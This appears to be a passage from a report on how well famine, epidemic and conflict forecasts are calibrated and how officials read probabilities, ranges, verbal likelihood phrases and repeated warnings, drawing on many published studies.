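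The March 2026 paper contains no results from forecasts made in advance, because the first outcomes weren't due until May. Pedersen scheduled the first Brier scores for June, figures on hits and false alarms for September, and a comparison of stated chances with actual frequencies for March 2027. He also planned to submit a fuller evaluation to *Nature Food* in the second half of 2026. Anyone using the percentages should first check the scores in the public record.

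The food systems compare as follows:

| System | Time ahead | Result | Baseline | Gives probabilities | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET, 25 countries (Bertetti and colleagues) | Next few months | 78% in the right phase | 76% for no change | No | Forecasts made in advance |
| IFPRI model (Food Security Portal) | 3 to 6 months | 87–89% of crises caught, about 70% of alerts right | None given | Not in published results | 2025 data kept out of training |
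| News model (Balashankar and colleagues) | Up to 12 months | "46% higher accuracy" | Unnamed existing systems | Not in published results | Past data |
| CERES (Pedersen) | 90 days | Brier score of 0.0066 | 0.0494 for a rule based on the current phase | Yes | Four past crises, known in advance |

### Epidemics

Epidemic forecasters can test calibration much sooner, because they forecast every week and usually learn the outcome within a month. In challenges such as FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, evaluators can check how often the prediction intervals contain the outcome.

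Average coverage over a season can hide failures in the weeks when hospital admissions suddenly rise or fall. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain 96% of outcomes in 27 steady weeks but only 40% in three weeks of sudden change. Its average over the 30-week season is still about 90%, so it looks well calibrated even though it fails in the weeks when a hospital manager needs it most. Having results from 50 states doesn't help much, because a national wave changes direction in many states at once and the intervals then miss together. Evaluators should therefore report coverage separately for the weeks around turning points.

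Human experts were overconfident about COVID-19. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians in April 2020. For each of four questions about the pandemic at the end of the year, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Depending on the question, the range contained the answer for 36 to 57% of the experts, compared with 8 to 20% of members of the public. The experts' median forecast of British deaths was 30,000, and the official count was 75,346.

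The researchers recruited the experts through social media, so they may not represent the smaller group who advised the government. But an official who got a "75%" range from an expert like these should have treated it as having roughly a 50% chance of containing the actual outcome.

Forecasts that researchers published during the 2014 Ebola outbreak did little better. According to a review that Recchia and colleagues cite, only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven predictions that the review identified as best cases were still too high. Most evaluations of COVID-19 models that Recchia and colleagues cite found the models reasonably accurate a short time ahead but much less accurate further out, which agrees with the CDC's experience with Ebola.

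### Armed conflict

Conflict researchers have run the most careful public test in any of these fields. In the first VIEWS competition, teams forecast the change in deaths from armed conflict, and Hegre and colleagues report that a rule predicting no change beat most of the models. For the 2023/24 challenge, teams first forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data from before that year. In June 2024, they submitted forecasts for the 12 months starting in July and could not change them afterwards.

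The main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers. It is the average distance between the actual death toll and the tolls the forecaster thought possible, minus half the average distance between those possible tolls. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a district a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 20 deaths scores 0.2 if nobody dies and 16.2 if 20 people die. A forecaster who always predicts no deaths would score 0 and 20 in those two cases.

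If the 10% is exactly right, her CRPS averages 1.8 and the other forecaster's averages 2.0, so knowing the risk exactly makes her score only 10% better than ignoring it would. If the true chance were 1% and she knew it, her score would be only 1% better. Small differences in CRPS can therefore reflect large differences in what forecasters know, and a ministry that saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the better forecast was useless.

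*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists country-level scores for conflict-death forecasts from 2018 to 2023, where lower is better. Always forecasting zero scored 56.8. A benchmark that treated each country's death tolls in the past 12 months as the possible tolls for next year scored 49.4. Only six of the 16 models listed did better, and the best scored 44.9. Elaborate models can also do far worse, and one on the list scored more than 44 million because it assigned probability to impossibly large death tolls.

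Only two models beat all four benchmarks on all three of the challenge's scores. One was Randahl and Vegelius's own model, which estimates the chance that a country moves between four states (peace, escalation, war and de-escalation) and then how many people will die in each. The other came from the team behind Conflict Forecast. The models were ranked on years that had already passed, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the sealed forecasts.

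*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich forecast deaths in each VIEWS grid cell. Fewer than 0.4% of the monthly observations in the group's training data had any deaths. One model estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell, and another estimates how many there would be. The group combines the two into 1,000 possible death tolls for each cell and month, most of them zero. When the VIEWS team scored the sealed forecasts for 2024–25, the Munich models came first among the grid-level entries.

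The forecasts' lead over the simplest rule, which is to predict zero deaths everywhere, is small and varies a lot from year to year. The main Munich model's CRPS was 10 to 12% better than that rule's in 2018, 2019 and 2020, but only 1 to 2% better in 2021 and 2022, when the rate of conflict deaths in these regions was seven to nine times that of 2020. The score depends almost entirely on the number of deaths, with a correlation of 0.99998 between the two across the six years. The only fair test is to compare forecasts with a benchmark in the same year, because a better score in a calmer year doesn't mean that the forecasts improved.

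The Munich models, like others, predict where violence will happen better than when. An official can use them to choose where to station mediators for a year, but should be wary of a forecast that points to a particular month. The models also tend to assign a raised risk to peaceful cells next to a war zone, and violence often doesn't follow. In one case they made the opposite error, for a cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border. More than 99% of the possible death tolls in the forecast were zero, but a significant number of people died there.

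Wars that start after a long peace are the hardest to forecast. Past violence is the strongest predictor in most models, but Mueller and Rauh found that it helps little in these cases. Poverty, weak government and similar causes change too slowly to show which month fighting will start, and data on them often arrive late. A conflict forecasting system's high average score mostly reflects its forecasts for places where people already expect violence.

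### Language models as forecasters

Language models have become good general forecasters very quickly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points. An agency could now afford near-professional forecasts for every district, every week.

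A tie on general questions is weak evidence about famine or war, because errors on rare events hardly affect an average score. Suppose the true risk of famine in a district is 5% and a language model forecasts 1%. Its expected Brier score is worse by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. Five such mistakes in a tournament of 300 questions would raise its average by less than 0.00003. But an official who acts when the risk reaches 4% would fail to act if they relied on the model's forecast. Metaculus's logarithmic score penalises the mistake much more, but mainly when the famine happens, which is only 5% of the time.

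Forecasting tournaments mostly test how well a model assesses known dangers, because people tend to write questions about places already in the news. An early-warning system also has to detect danger in countries that nobody is asking about.

A fairer test would ask a language model for a forecast every month for every area that the IPC covers, or every country in the VIEWS data, and store the forecasts so that no one can change them later. A model with internet access could repeat FEWS NET's latest projection, so evaluators should compare its forecasts with that projection as well as with the no-change rule. The test has to use new events because the model's training data may include past ones.

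### How many forecasts a test needs

Testing calibration takes far longer for rare events than for common ones. The table shows roughly how many independent forecasts an evaluator needs to detect that a forecaster always understates a risk by half, using the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the error and a 5% risk of a false finding).

| Stated chance | True chance | Forecasts needed | Crises expected if the stated chance were right |
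|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 20% | 85 | 9 |
| 5% | 10% | 185 | 9 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4,950 | 10 |

To detect a large calibration error in forecasts of rare events, an evaluator needs enough forecasts to expect about ten crises, whatever the stated probability. Detecting smaller errors requires many more. For war after a decade of peace, where the monthly risk is about 0.2%, a system covering 100 such countries would produce 1,200 forecasts a year, so the evaluation would take about four years. Famines are rarer. Pedersen counts fewer than 15 documented Phase 5 declarations since 2010, or less than one a year, so ten would take more than a decade. One war or drought can also cause several famines, which together provide little more evidence than a single case.

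Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence about accuracy than their number suggests. Pedersen estimates that a full check of CERES needs 2,500 to 5,000 forecasts with known outcomes and will take 12 to 24 months. Weekly forecasts for 43 countries produce about 2,200 a year. But each covers 90 days, so 13 consecutive forecasts for the same country mostly describe the same outcome. The 43 countries have only about 170 non-overlapping periods a year, and at that rate 2,500 independent results would take more than 14 years.

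Pedersen plans to re-estimate his weights as results come in, which is sensible, but the old track record will then belong to a system that no longer exists. An agency could run the old and new versions side by side for a few seasons and score both.

Evaluators can learn sooner from more common events such as Phase 3, which is frequent enough for a calibration test within a few years. A system that fails this test deserves little trust on famine. Passing is weaker evidence about its famine forecasts, because famine usually involves war, blocked aid and mass displacement, which matter less at Phase 3. Pooling countries also produces more cases, but it can hide opposite biases, as in Hamill's example of the three students.

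### What a warning should say about its record

Forecasters can report their record even when they don't publish probabilities. A FEWS NET map that shows Phase 4 in a Somali district next season could carry a note like this: "In 24 past outlooks for Somalia, made four to eight months ahead, 62% of our projections named the right phase and 27% were too severe. When we projected Phase 4, the outcome was more often a milder phase." The note should use Somalia's figures, because the 78% figure for all countries would give officials too much confidence.

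The forecaster should also give the score of a simple rule for the same places, and state whether the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. If the system is too new to have a record, or the event too rare, the forecaster should say how many similar cases the estimate rests on. An official who reads "We put the risk of famine at 10%, based on five comparable seasons, one of which ended in famine" can see that the 10% is largely a judgement.

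With enough cases, the forecaster can turn the record into a probability. Suppose that 45 of the last 100 districts projected to reach Phase 4 did so, and another 35 reached only Phase 3. The next district with that projection would have an estimated 45% chance of reaching Phase 4 and an 80% chance of reaching Phase 3 or 4. An official who would pay for emergency food at a 30% risk of Phase 4 should pay for it. One whose threshold is 60% should wait or choose a cheaper measure that would also help in Phase 3.

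## Whether decision makers understand and want stated uncertainty

A 45% chance of Phase 4 helps an official only if she wants the number and interprets it correctly. For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (2026), Christen, Ombajo and colleagues asked people who had taken part in Covid-19 policy discussions what had given them confidence in an epidemic forecast. In high-income countries, 72% of respondents chose explicit presentation of uncertainty, compared with 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% in low-income countries.

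The survey had 143 respondents from 46 countries, but these percentages come from only 73 of them. The 23% is three people out of 13, so the true share in low-income countries could plausibly be from 8% to 50%. There is stronger evidence for a gap between richer and poorer countries, since 28 of 37 people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries chose uncertainty, against 15 of 48 in the poorer two groups. A bigger worry is that the respondents probably know more about models than most officials do, because the researchers found them through professional networks, social media and a modelling conference. Respondents were also recalling events from several years earlier.

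Officials in poorer countries may seldom have named stated uncertainty as a reason for confidence because forecasters had given it to them much less often, so the low figures don't show that they dislike seeing it. Some also lacked the background to use it. Thirteen of 50 respondents in lower-middle-income countries and four of 19 in low-income ones said they hadn't understood the modelling methods, against one of 33 in high-income countries. People in the poorer countries most often gained confidence from knowing the modellers' earlier work.

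Christen and colleagues also interviewed 13 people and analysed 11 of the interviews. One policymaker said "the issue is more about a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests. An Icelandic health official said decision makers wanted to know if things would be "twice as bad, half as bad, or about the same". Interviewees in Sweden, Zimbabwe, Laos and Britain had used scenarios to compare possible measures. Many wanted a modeller in the room to answer questions.

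An official can use a probability to make a yes-or-no decision. If she is deciding whether to order tests, "a 70% chance that stocks will run out by March" is more informative than "stocks will run out", and just as easy to apply to the order. But she can't use an interval for the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, because she would have to convert it into a number of tests herself.

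Officials also disagree about whether numerical probabilities help them. Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *From scientific models to decisions*, interviewed 15 emergency decision makers and 17 scientists in New Zealand. One decision maker recalled scientists saying, after two earthquakes in 2011, that there was a 40% chance of another or that it was a once-in-40-year event, and said that without an advanced mathematics degree "it just doesn't mean anything to you". Another had told a scientist, "I really need you to tell me 40%, 80%". A third, who had once received a flood model that ignored sea walls, didn't think a percentage would have helped much and wanted to know what the model was based on.

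The first complaint may have been more about the missing time period than the mathematics. A once-in-40-year event has a 2.5% chance in any one year and about a 40% chance over 20 years, so both statements could have been true. A forecaster could satisfy all three officials by giving the number, the period it covers and the most important thing the model leaves out.

### Words and numbers

Many forecasters write "likely" or "a moderate chance" instead of giving numbers. Irwin and Mandel (2022) point out in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* that intelligence agencies often do this. Some organisations publish a scale that defines each phrase. In US intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, and in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means more than 90%.

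Few members of the public interpret the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the phrases on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. An official who made the same mistake and acted only on probabilities above 80% would wait, even though the probability the forecaster meant was high enough for her to act.

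Publishing the scale elsewhere in the document does little good, because people rarely look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that when Budescu's team gave readers a link to the table of meanings, readers opened it about one time in eight. Printing the range beside the phrase raised the share of answers that matched the panel's definitions from 27% to 40%.

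Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 924 members of the public, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how far it overlapped with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%, so an answer of 1 to 15% would share 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range stood in brackets beside them. Putting the range in a linked table, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, helped much less.

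The overlap wasn't 100% even though the answer was on the page. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, that some readers can't entirely suppress their own view of how likely the event is. If so, a reader who thinks famine is improbable will interpret a forecaster's 60% as a lower probability, whatever the format.

Readers who are given numbers may not need the words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people recruited online read a judgement written to NATO's standard. Those who saw a numerical range, with or without words, understood the judgement better than those who saw only words. An organisation that wants to keep its phrases could follow Budescu's (2016) advice to the climate panel, which was to print the range every time and let authors narrow it, for example to "Likely (65–75%)".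 A famine warning in that form would be close to a probability forecast.

Printing the number beside the phrase worked best with the public, but it failed with most of the professionals in one small study. Craig, James and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating uncertain future climate risk*, tested 45 people who work for weather and disaster agencies in Madagascar, the kind of people who receive crisis forecasts. When shown "virtually certain [99-100%]", only 24% chose the correct probability. Some participants said they had relied on what they already knew instead of the document. The result comes from a small group and a single phrase.

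Another remedy is to fit the scale to the way people already use the words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) asked people which numbers each phrase could stand for and used the answers to set the boundaries between phrases. Readers understood the resulting scales better than those of the climate panel and of US and British intelligence. The researchers based the intelligence scale on the judgements of a small group of Canadian analysts and tested it on British analysts.

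Describing a probability in words can also imply a recommendation. "There is a small chance of famine" and "famine is unlikely" could both describe a 10% risk, but the first sounds like a reason to prepare and the second like a reason not to. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that phrases conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. A forecaster's choice of phrase can therefore influence the decision, perhaps without her noticing. If she wants to make a recommendation, she can write it in a separate sentence so that the official can see it and disagree.

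Some forecasters state their own confidence, such as "low confidence", alongside a range or a graph. An interviewee at an international organisation told Christen and colleagues that such labels were more intuitive than statistics, but people don't respond to them consistently. In one of the experiments in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants made decisions from temperature forecasts that already showed a range. When the forecaster added that confidence was low, between 32% and 41% of participants took more risk, depending on how wide the range was. Widening the range is usually better than adding a label, because some readers will treat the label as a reason to ignore the range.

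Officials' overconfidence in their own judgements may also affect how they read forecasts. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from national security officials in over 40 NATO member and partner countries. When the officials, about 1,900 of them, gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). An official who is used to feeling 90% sure may therefore find a well-calibrated 60% forecast weak, even though the statements she feels 90% sure of are true about as often. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, so a forecaster could reasonably ask officials to do similar training before they start using its forecasts.

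### Ways to show a spread of outcomes

A percentage can also be written as a natural frequency, a count of cases such as "in three of every ten seasons like this one, the harvest fails". Counts make it easier to compare false alarms with correct warnings because both are counted out of the same total, as in the earlier example of 1,000 districts. According to the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, guidance for British government analysts, research shows no clear preference between percentages and fractions. It advises analysts to keep the form their readers already use and the same total throughout, since "1 in 50" and "2 in 100" are the same risk but look different. Some people also take "1 in 100" to mean that researchers studied only 100 people.

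Prediction intervals suit quantities, such as hospital admissions or the number of hungry people, but very wide ones can annoy officials. For *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 modellers and 12 officials and advisers in 13 countries and territories about Covid-19. Advisers in New Zealand called graphs with enormous uncertainty "crayon diagrams" because someone could have drawn them with a crayon. Decision makers in Hong Kong and mainland China found wide intervals confusing and asked for estimates they could act on. A forecaster can't honestly narrow the interval, but she can say which decisions would be the same anywhere within it. If even the bottom of the range would fill the hospitals, for example, officials know they need more capacity.

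Intervals over time are usually shown in a fan chart, which has a central line for the forecast and shaded bands around it that typically contain 50% and 95% of the simulated outcomes. McCabe, Kont and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models*, warn that fan charts can badly understate how high an epidemic will peak. Suppose a model simulates three epidemics that peak in weeks 4, 6 and 8. Each has 12,000 cases a day at its peak and 3,000 a day in the other two of those weeks. A central line drawn through the median for each week would show 3,000 in all three weeks, though every simulation reached 12,000. A hospital manager who read the peak off that line would prepare for a quarter of the patients.

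Modellers can avoid this by drawing individual simulated epidemics. New Zealand's modellers settled on 10 to 15 curves, picked roughly at random from within the band, and Australia's also drew a sample of curves. After seeing them every week, Australian policymakers could tell by eye when a forecast was more uncertain than usual. Several teams refused to show any central line because officials fixated on it. But when South Korea's modellers showed several estimates during the Delta wave, the government responded, "We are going up or going down?", and they switched to a single best estimate for the Omicron wave.

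South Korea's experience is the best argument for showing a single curve, but a modeller could have answered the officials' question without one, by saying "probably up, with about a 75% chance". The choice between one curve and many matters less when a sentence above the graph answers the question officials will ask.

Decision makers often need to know whether something will run out. McCabe and colleagues simulated two strategies for controlling Covid-19, one that imposed restrictions on fixed dates and one that imposed them once intensive care units reached a certain number of patients. The middle curves looked very similar, but demand passed 1,500 intensive care beds in 50% of the simulations with fixed dates and 70% of those with the reactive strategy. An official who saw only the fan charts could easily have concluded that the choice didn't matter.

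A threshold-crossing probability of this kind still leaves out how far and for how long demand stays above the limit. Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues (2025), in *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, offer a way to add that. For each simulation, their software takes the number of patients above capacity on each day and adds up the days. It then averages the totals over all the simulations. Their invented example has 750 hospital beds, a period of 200 days and 1,727 simulations:

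| | Do nothing | Close schools | Require masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding capacity | Not given | 49% | 53% |
| Average patient-days above capacity | 45,513 | 3,862 | 3,267 |
| Change from doing nothing | – | −91.5% | −92.8% |

Closing schools looks better on the first measure and requiring masks looks better on the second, because the wave passes more quickly with masks. The software treats ten patients too many for ten days as no worse than one too many for 100 days. For a hospital that can fit one extra patient but not ten, the first case is worse, so Wiggins and colleagues advise against using the figure alone.

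Nine modellers and seven Canadian decision makers helped refine the toolkit in workshops. The decision makers were interested in the fan charts and the standard written descriptions, while the modellers wanted to extract the chance of crossing different thresholds. This is some evidence against the view that officials want threshold probabilities, but seven people are too few to settle the question. The workshops involved no real decisions, so they didn't show whether the toolkit improves decision making.

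Scenarios don't include probabilities, and both the officials and the scientists in New Zealand liked them. But when Craig and colleagues gave participants in Madagascar three possible climate futures, over a third thought they were meant to pick the one relevant to their sector. A forecaster should say in the first line that any of the scenarios could happen to everyone, and whether some are more likely than others.

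Almost everything known about how officials respond to graphs comes from asking them what they liked, but people can like a graph and still misread it. Hadley, Holliman and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing epidemiological models for policy*, propose measuring how long users take to answer a question from a graph and how accurately they remember it. Any forecasting team could do this with a few colleagues from another department.

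### Rewriting "cases will peak at 12,000"

Suppose a health ministry receives the forecast "cases will peak at 12,000", meaning daily cases this winter. A reader can plan for 12,000, and will do so with no idea that the plan has perhaps an even chance of falling short. Suppose also that the region's hospitals can cope with up to 15,000 cases a day. With invented but consistent numbers, the same model output could read in any of these ways:

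| Wording | What it lets a reader do | What a reader can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Daily cases will peak at between 6,000 and 24,000. We put the chance of a peak outside that range at 10%." | Order supplies for a high or a low peak; see how unsure the modellers are | Treat all figures in the range as equally likely, or 24,000 as the worst possible |
| "There is a 30% chance that daily cases will pass 15,000, the most our hospitals can cope with, before 1 April." | Compare 30% with an action threshold and decide whether to open extra wards | Hear 30% as "no"; forget that cases could go far beyond 15,000 |
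| "We simulated this winter 20 times. Daily cases passed 15,000 in six simulations and 20,000 in two." | Picture an ordinary bad winter and an extreme one; repeat it to a minister without a graph | Mistake simulations for past winters; assume that the 20 cover everything that could happen |

The second wording, followed by the range from the first, is the most useful for someone deciding about wards. Unlike the other wordings, it requires the forecaster to know the hospitals' limit, and a neighbouring region that can cope with only 10,000 cases learns little from it. The ministry could publish the chance of passing several levels, say 65% for 10,000, 30% for 15,000 and 10% for 20,000, so that each region can look up the level that matches its own limit.

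The wording of a forecast must also stay accurate when people repeat it. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees stressed that advisers explain what modellers tell them to someone more senior, who may explain it again. Someone who hears "between 6,000 and 24,000" is likely to repeat it as "about 15,000", the midpoint, which was never the forecast. "Six winters out of 20" is more likely to be repeated accurately, at least if nobody shortens it. Christen and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise complex model outputs for policymakers. An agency that tries this should check that the summary keeps the probability, place and date.

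### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Forecasters worry that stating their uncertainty will make people stop listening. A scientist told Dhungana and colleagues that conversations about uncertainty can quickly end with people saying "we just don't believe anything because you don't know what you're doing".

Experiments on the public suggest that stating uncertainty usually has a small effect on credibility, and that the effect depends on the wording. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* finds that giving a numerical range mostly has a neutral or positive effect, though a few studies found harm. A vague caveat such as "There is some uncertainty around this estimate" may cause more distrust than a range does. This makes sense because only the range shows that the forecaster has measured the uncertainty. Readers also seem to prefer narrow ranges, which gives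 forecasters an incentive to understate their uncertainty.

Randomised trials of medical information had similar results. In one experiment in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, with 2,068 participants from several countries, ranges and caveats mostly made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the information. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports trials in Norway and the United States about wearing glasses to avoid Covid-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made people in Norway trust it less, while the drop in the US trial was much smaller and not statistically significant. Stating the uncertainty also made people less willing to wear glasses. This isn't necessarily a failure of communication, since people have good reason to be less keen on a measure when they learn it may not work.

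Persuading officials is also different from keeping their trust. If a donor gives less after reading "40%" than after reading "famine is coming", the forecaster has been less persuasive but may not have lost any trust. She would lose trust later if she announced every 40% risk as a coming famine, because most of those famines wouldn't happen.

Whether numbers or words better preserve a forecaster's credibility depends on the outcome. In Collins and Mandel's experiments, when an event forecast as improbable happened, forecasters who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the improbable event didn't happen, those who had used words were seen as more credible. The format made no difference for events forecast as probable. A forecaster of rare disasters will therefore usually look slightly more credible using words, except when a disaster happens.

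Nobody has run comparable experiments in these fields to measure the loss of trust among officials, so forecasters have to rely on what officials say. The survey by Christen and colleagues is mildly reassuring because most respondents in richer countries counted stated uncertainty as a reason for confidence. The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit says that openness doesn't undermine trust, but also that decision makers may react badly and lose confidence when the uncertainty is large. It advises analysts to put two or three important caveats first, explain what they mean for the decision, and leave out the rest.

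### When the forecast has changed since last week

When a forecast goes from 30% to 60% in a week, it usually means that the forecaster learned something, though it can look like an admission of error. If her forecasts are well calibrated, she should expect them to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Suppose she says 30% today and there is a one in four chance that next week's data will raise it to 60%. The other three times in four, the data must lower it to 20%, because the average of next week's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal today's. If it didn't, she would already expect the forecast to rise or fall and should change it now.

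Forecasters are often tempted to smooth out changes in their forecasts. A forecaster who believes 60% but fears looking erratic might announce 45% this week and 60% the next, so an official who acts at 50% would act a week late. In *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, Burgeno notes this conflict between consistency and accuracy in weather forecasting and reports four experiments on whether the fear of looking erratic is justified. Participants decided whether to close schools as forecasts of a snowstorm changed from day to day.

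*The Impact of Inconsistent Forecasts on Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2018) describes an experiment with 363 participants that compared the effects of inconsistent and inaccurate forecasts. Earlier work had already established that inaccuracy reduces trust. Participants saw a snowfall forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made a snow-day decision, and learned on Wednesday how much snow had fallen. When the forecast changed, it changed by 1.5 inches on average, and half the changes crossed the six-inch threshold that mattered for the decision. In a further experiment on successive forecasts, changes raised trust, perhaps because they alerted people to the uncertainty, and the gain was larger when the forecasts included probabilities. Snow days are a low-stakes case, and a minister who has already announced a border closure based on last week's forecast may be less forgiving of a change.

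Hadley and colleagues interviewed public health officials and modellers, who agreed on keeping the same colours, scales and layout every week so that any visible change reflects a change in the forecast. Canada's public health agency published a projection in March 2021 and showed the same graph again in April with the new data drawn over it. Canadian officials had at first distrusted curves that ran off the top of the graph, but their confidence grew as the data came in.

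An update to a hospital planner might read, again with invented figures: "Last Monday we put the chance of needing more than 1,500 intensive care beds by 1 April at 30%. It is now 60%, mainly because admissions last week were above the top of our forecast range. This is higher than the 50% at which you planned to open the extra wards. By next Monday it could plausibly be 40% or 80%." The planner learns what changed and why, and the last sentence prepares her for another change. It also prompts her to ask whether it is safe to wait a week, which she would have no reason to ask if she thought the 60% was final.

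### Officials under pressure

The best experiments in this field tested members of the public who sat at a computer with nothing at stake. They include the studies showing that it helps to print a number beside a phrase, most of the trials on trust, and the snowstorm studies. How well their findings apply to a minister in a crisis is partly guesswork. Friedman found that security officials share common biases with the general public, which is a reason to expect them to misread "likely" too. The result from Madagascar is a reason to doubt that printing a number beside the word will be enough for them.

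Officials who have worked through a crisis agree that they had little time, wanted the forecast in terms of beds or tests, and trusted it more when they knew who had made it. They were speaking from memory, though, and often to people who build models. Their preferences are a sound guide to what officials will read, but less so to what they will understand, which nobody checked.

Christen and colleagues suggest doing research during simulations such as the World Health Organization's Polaris exercise. Organisers could tell half the teams that "hospitals are likely to exceed capacity" and the other half that there is "a 70% chance of exceeding 1,500 beds by 1 April". An hour later, while the teams were still under pressure, organisers would ask each one what the forecast had been and what it had decided to do. If the second group remembered the 70% and used it, this would be the first evidence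 from officials in favour of giving probabilities. If most of that group remembered only "likely", forecasters would do better to spend their effort on agreeing, before a crisis begins, what action a 70% chance should trigger.

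## Whether false alarms wear out the response

An official who agrees in advance to act on a 70% chance accepts that about three in ten warnings will be false alarms, or more at a lower threshold. In the harvest example, the official who protects every district with a risk above 20% acts on 25 warnings in a season, 13 of which are false alarms. This is still her cheapest policy, but only if the false alarms don't make her less willing to act on later warnings.

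The more frequent warnings are still the better choice if they make her somewhat less ready to respond. Following all 25 costs her 80 million and ignoring them all costs 150 million, so each tenth she ignores at random adds 7 million. An alarm set at 50% sounds only ten times and costs 110 million if she always follows it. She would have to ignore about 43% of the 25 warnings before the rarer alarm became the better choice.

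Officials might stop responding to warnings for several reasons. An official might decide that the forecaster is unreliable. She might get so used to warnings that she stops paying attention to them, even if they are accurate. Or her minister might blame her for money spent preparing for a harvest failure that didn't happen. A more accurate forecast would help only with the first problem, and a shorter list of warnings mainly with the second, though people often call all three alert fatigue.

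### Experiments with repeated warnings

False alarms are no reason to distrust a forecaster who gave the right probabilities. The harvest official could expect 13 false alarms from the percentages on her 25 warnings, and she got 13. If she had received 25 identical warnings without percentages, she would know only that more than half were wrong, and might reasonably doubt the next one.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether false alarms wear out the response by putting students in charge of a town's winter roads. On each of 60 nights, the students could spend $1,000 of play money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. A computer aid advised them when to salt, using a cut-off that varied between groups. The figures below come from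 LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

| Aid advises salt at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Frosts missed | False alarm ratio | Cost of always following the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | $70,000 |

Raising the aid's cut-off from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms, but students followed the advice no more closely. Their expected costs fell by only $16 a night, which could easily be chance. When the 20% aid's advice also included the night's probability of frost, students followed it more closely and their expected costs fell by $59 a night, almost half of what they could have saved by always following the aid.

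Students reported more trust as false alarms fell. Trust was highest, though only narrowly, for the aid with the 40% cut-off, which missed 11 of the 18 frosts and gave the most expensive advice. An agency that asks officials how much they trust its warnings could therefore reward a system for warning too rarely. The experiment is weaker evidence about systems whose warnings are usually right, because every aid was wrong more than half the time it advised salt.

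Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with recommendations directly. In each of 100 rounds, a student either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. For half the students the cost was 75 tokens, so with no forecast they did best by taking the risk, much as an official without a warning does best by leaving most districts alone. Paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. One group saw that chance, another saw only the advice "take the cost" or "take the risk", a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. The table shows how often students with a cost of 75 made the better choice:

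| What students saw | Paid when paying was better | Took the risk when that was better |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22% | 77% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 86% |
| Probability | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Students did slightly better with recommendations when the right choice was the one they would have made anyway, but much better with probabilities when they had to depart from it, as officials would have to do in acting on a crisis warning. The pattern was the same when the cost was 25 tokens and students usually chose to pay. Giving them both a recommendation and a probability kept most of the advantages of each.

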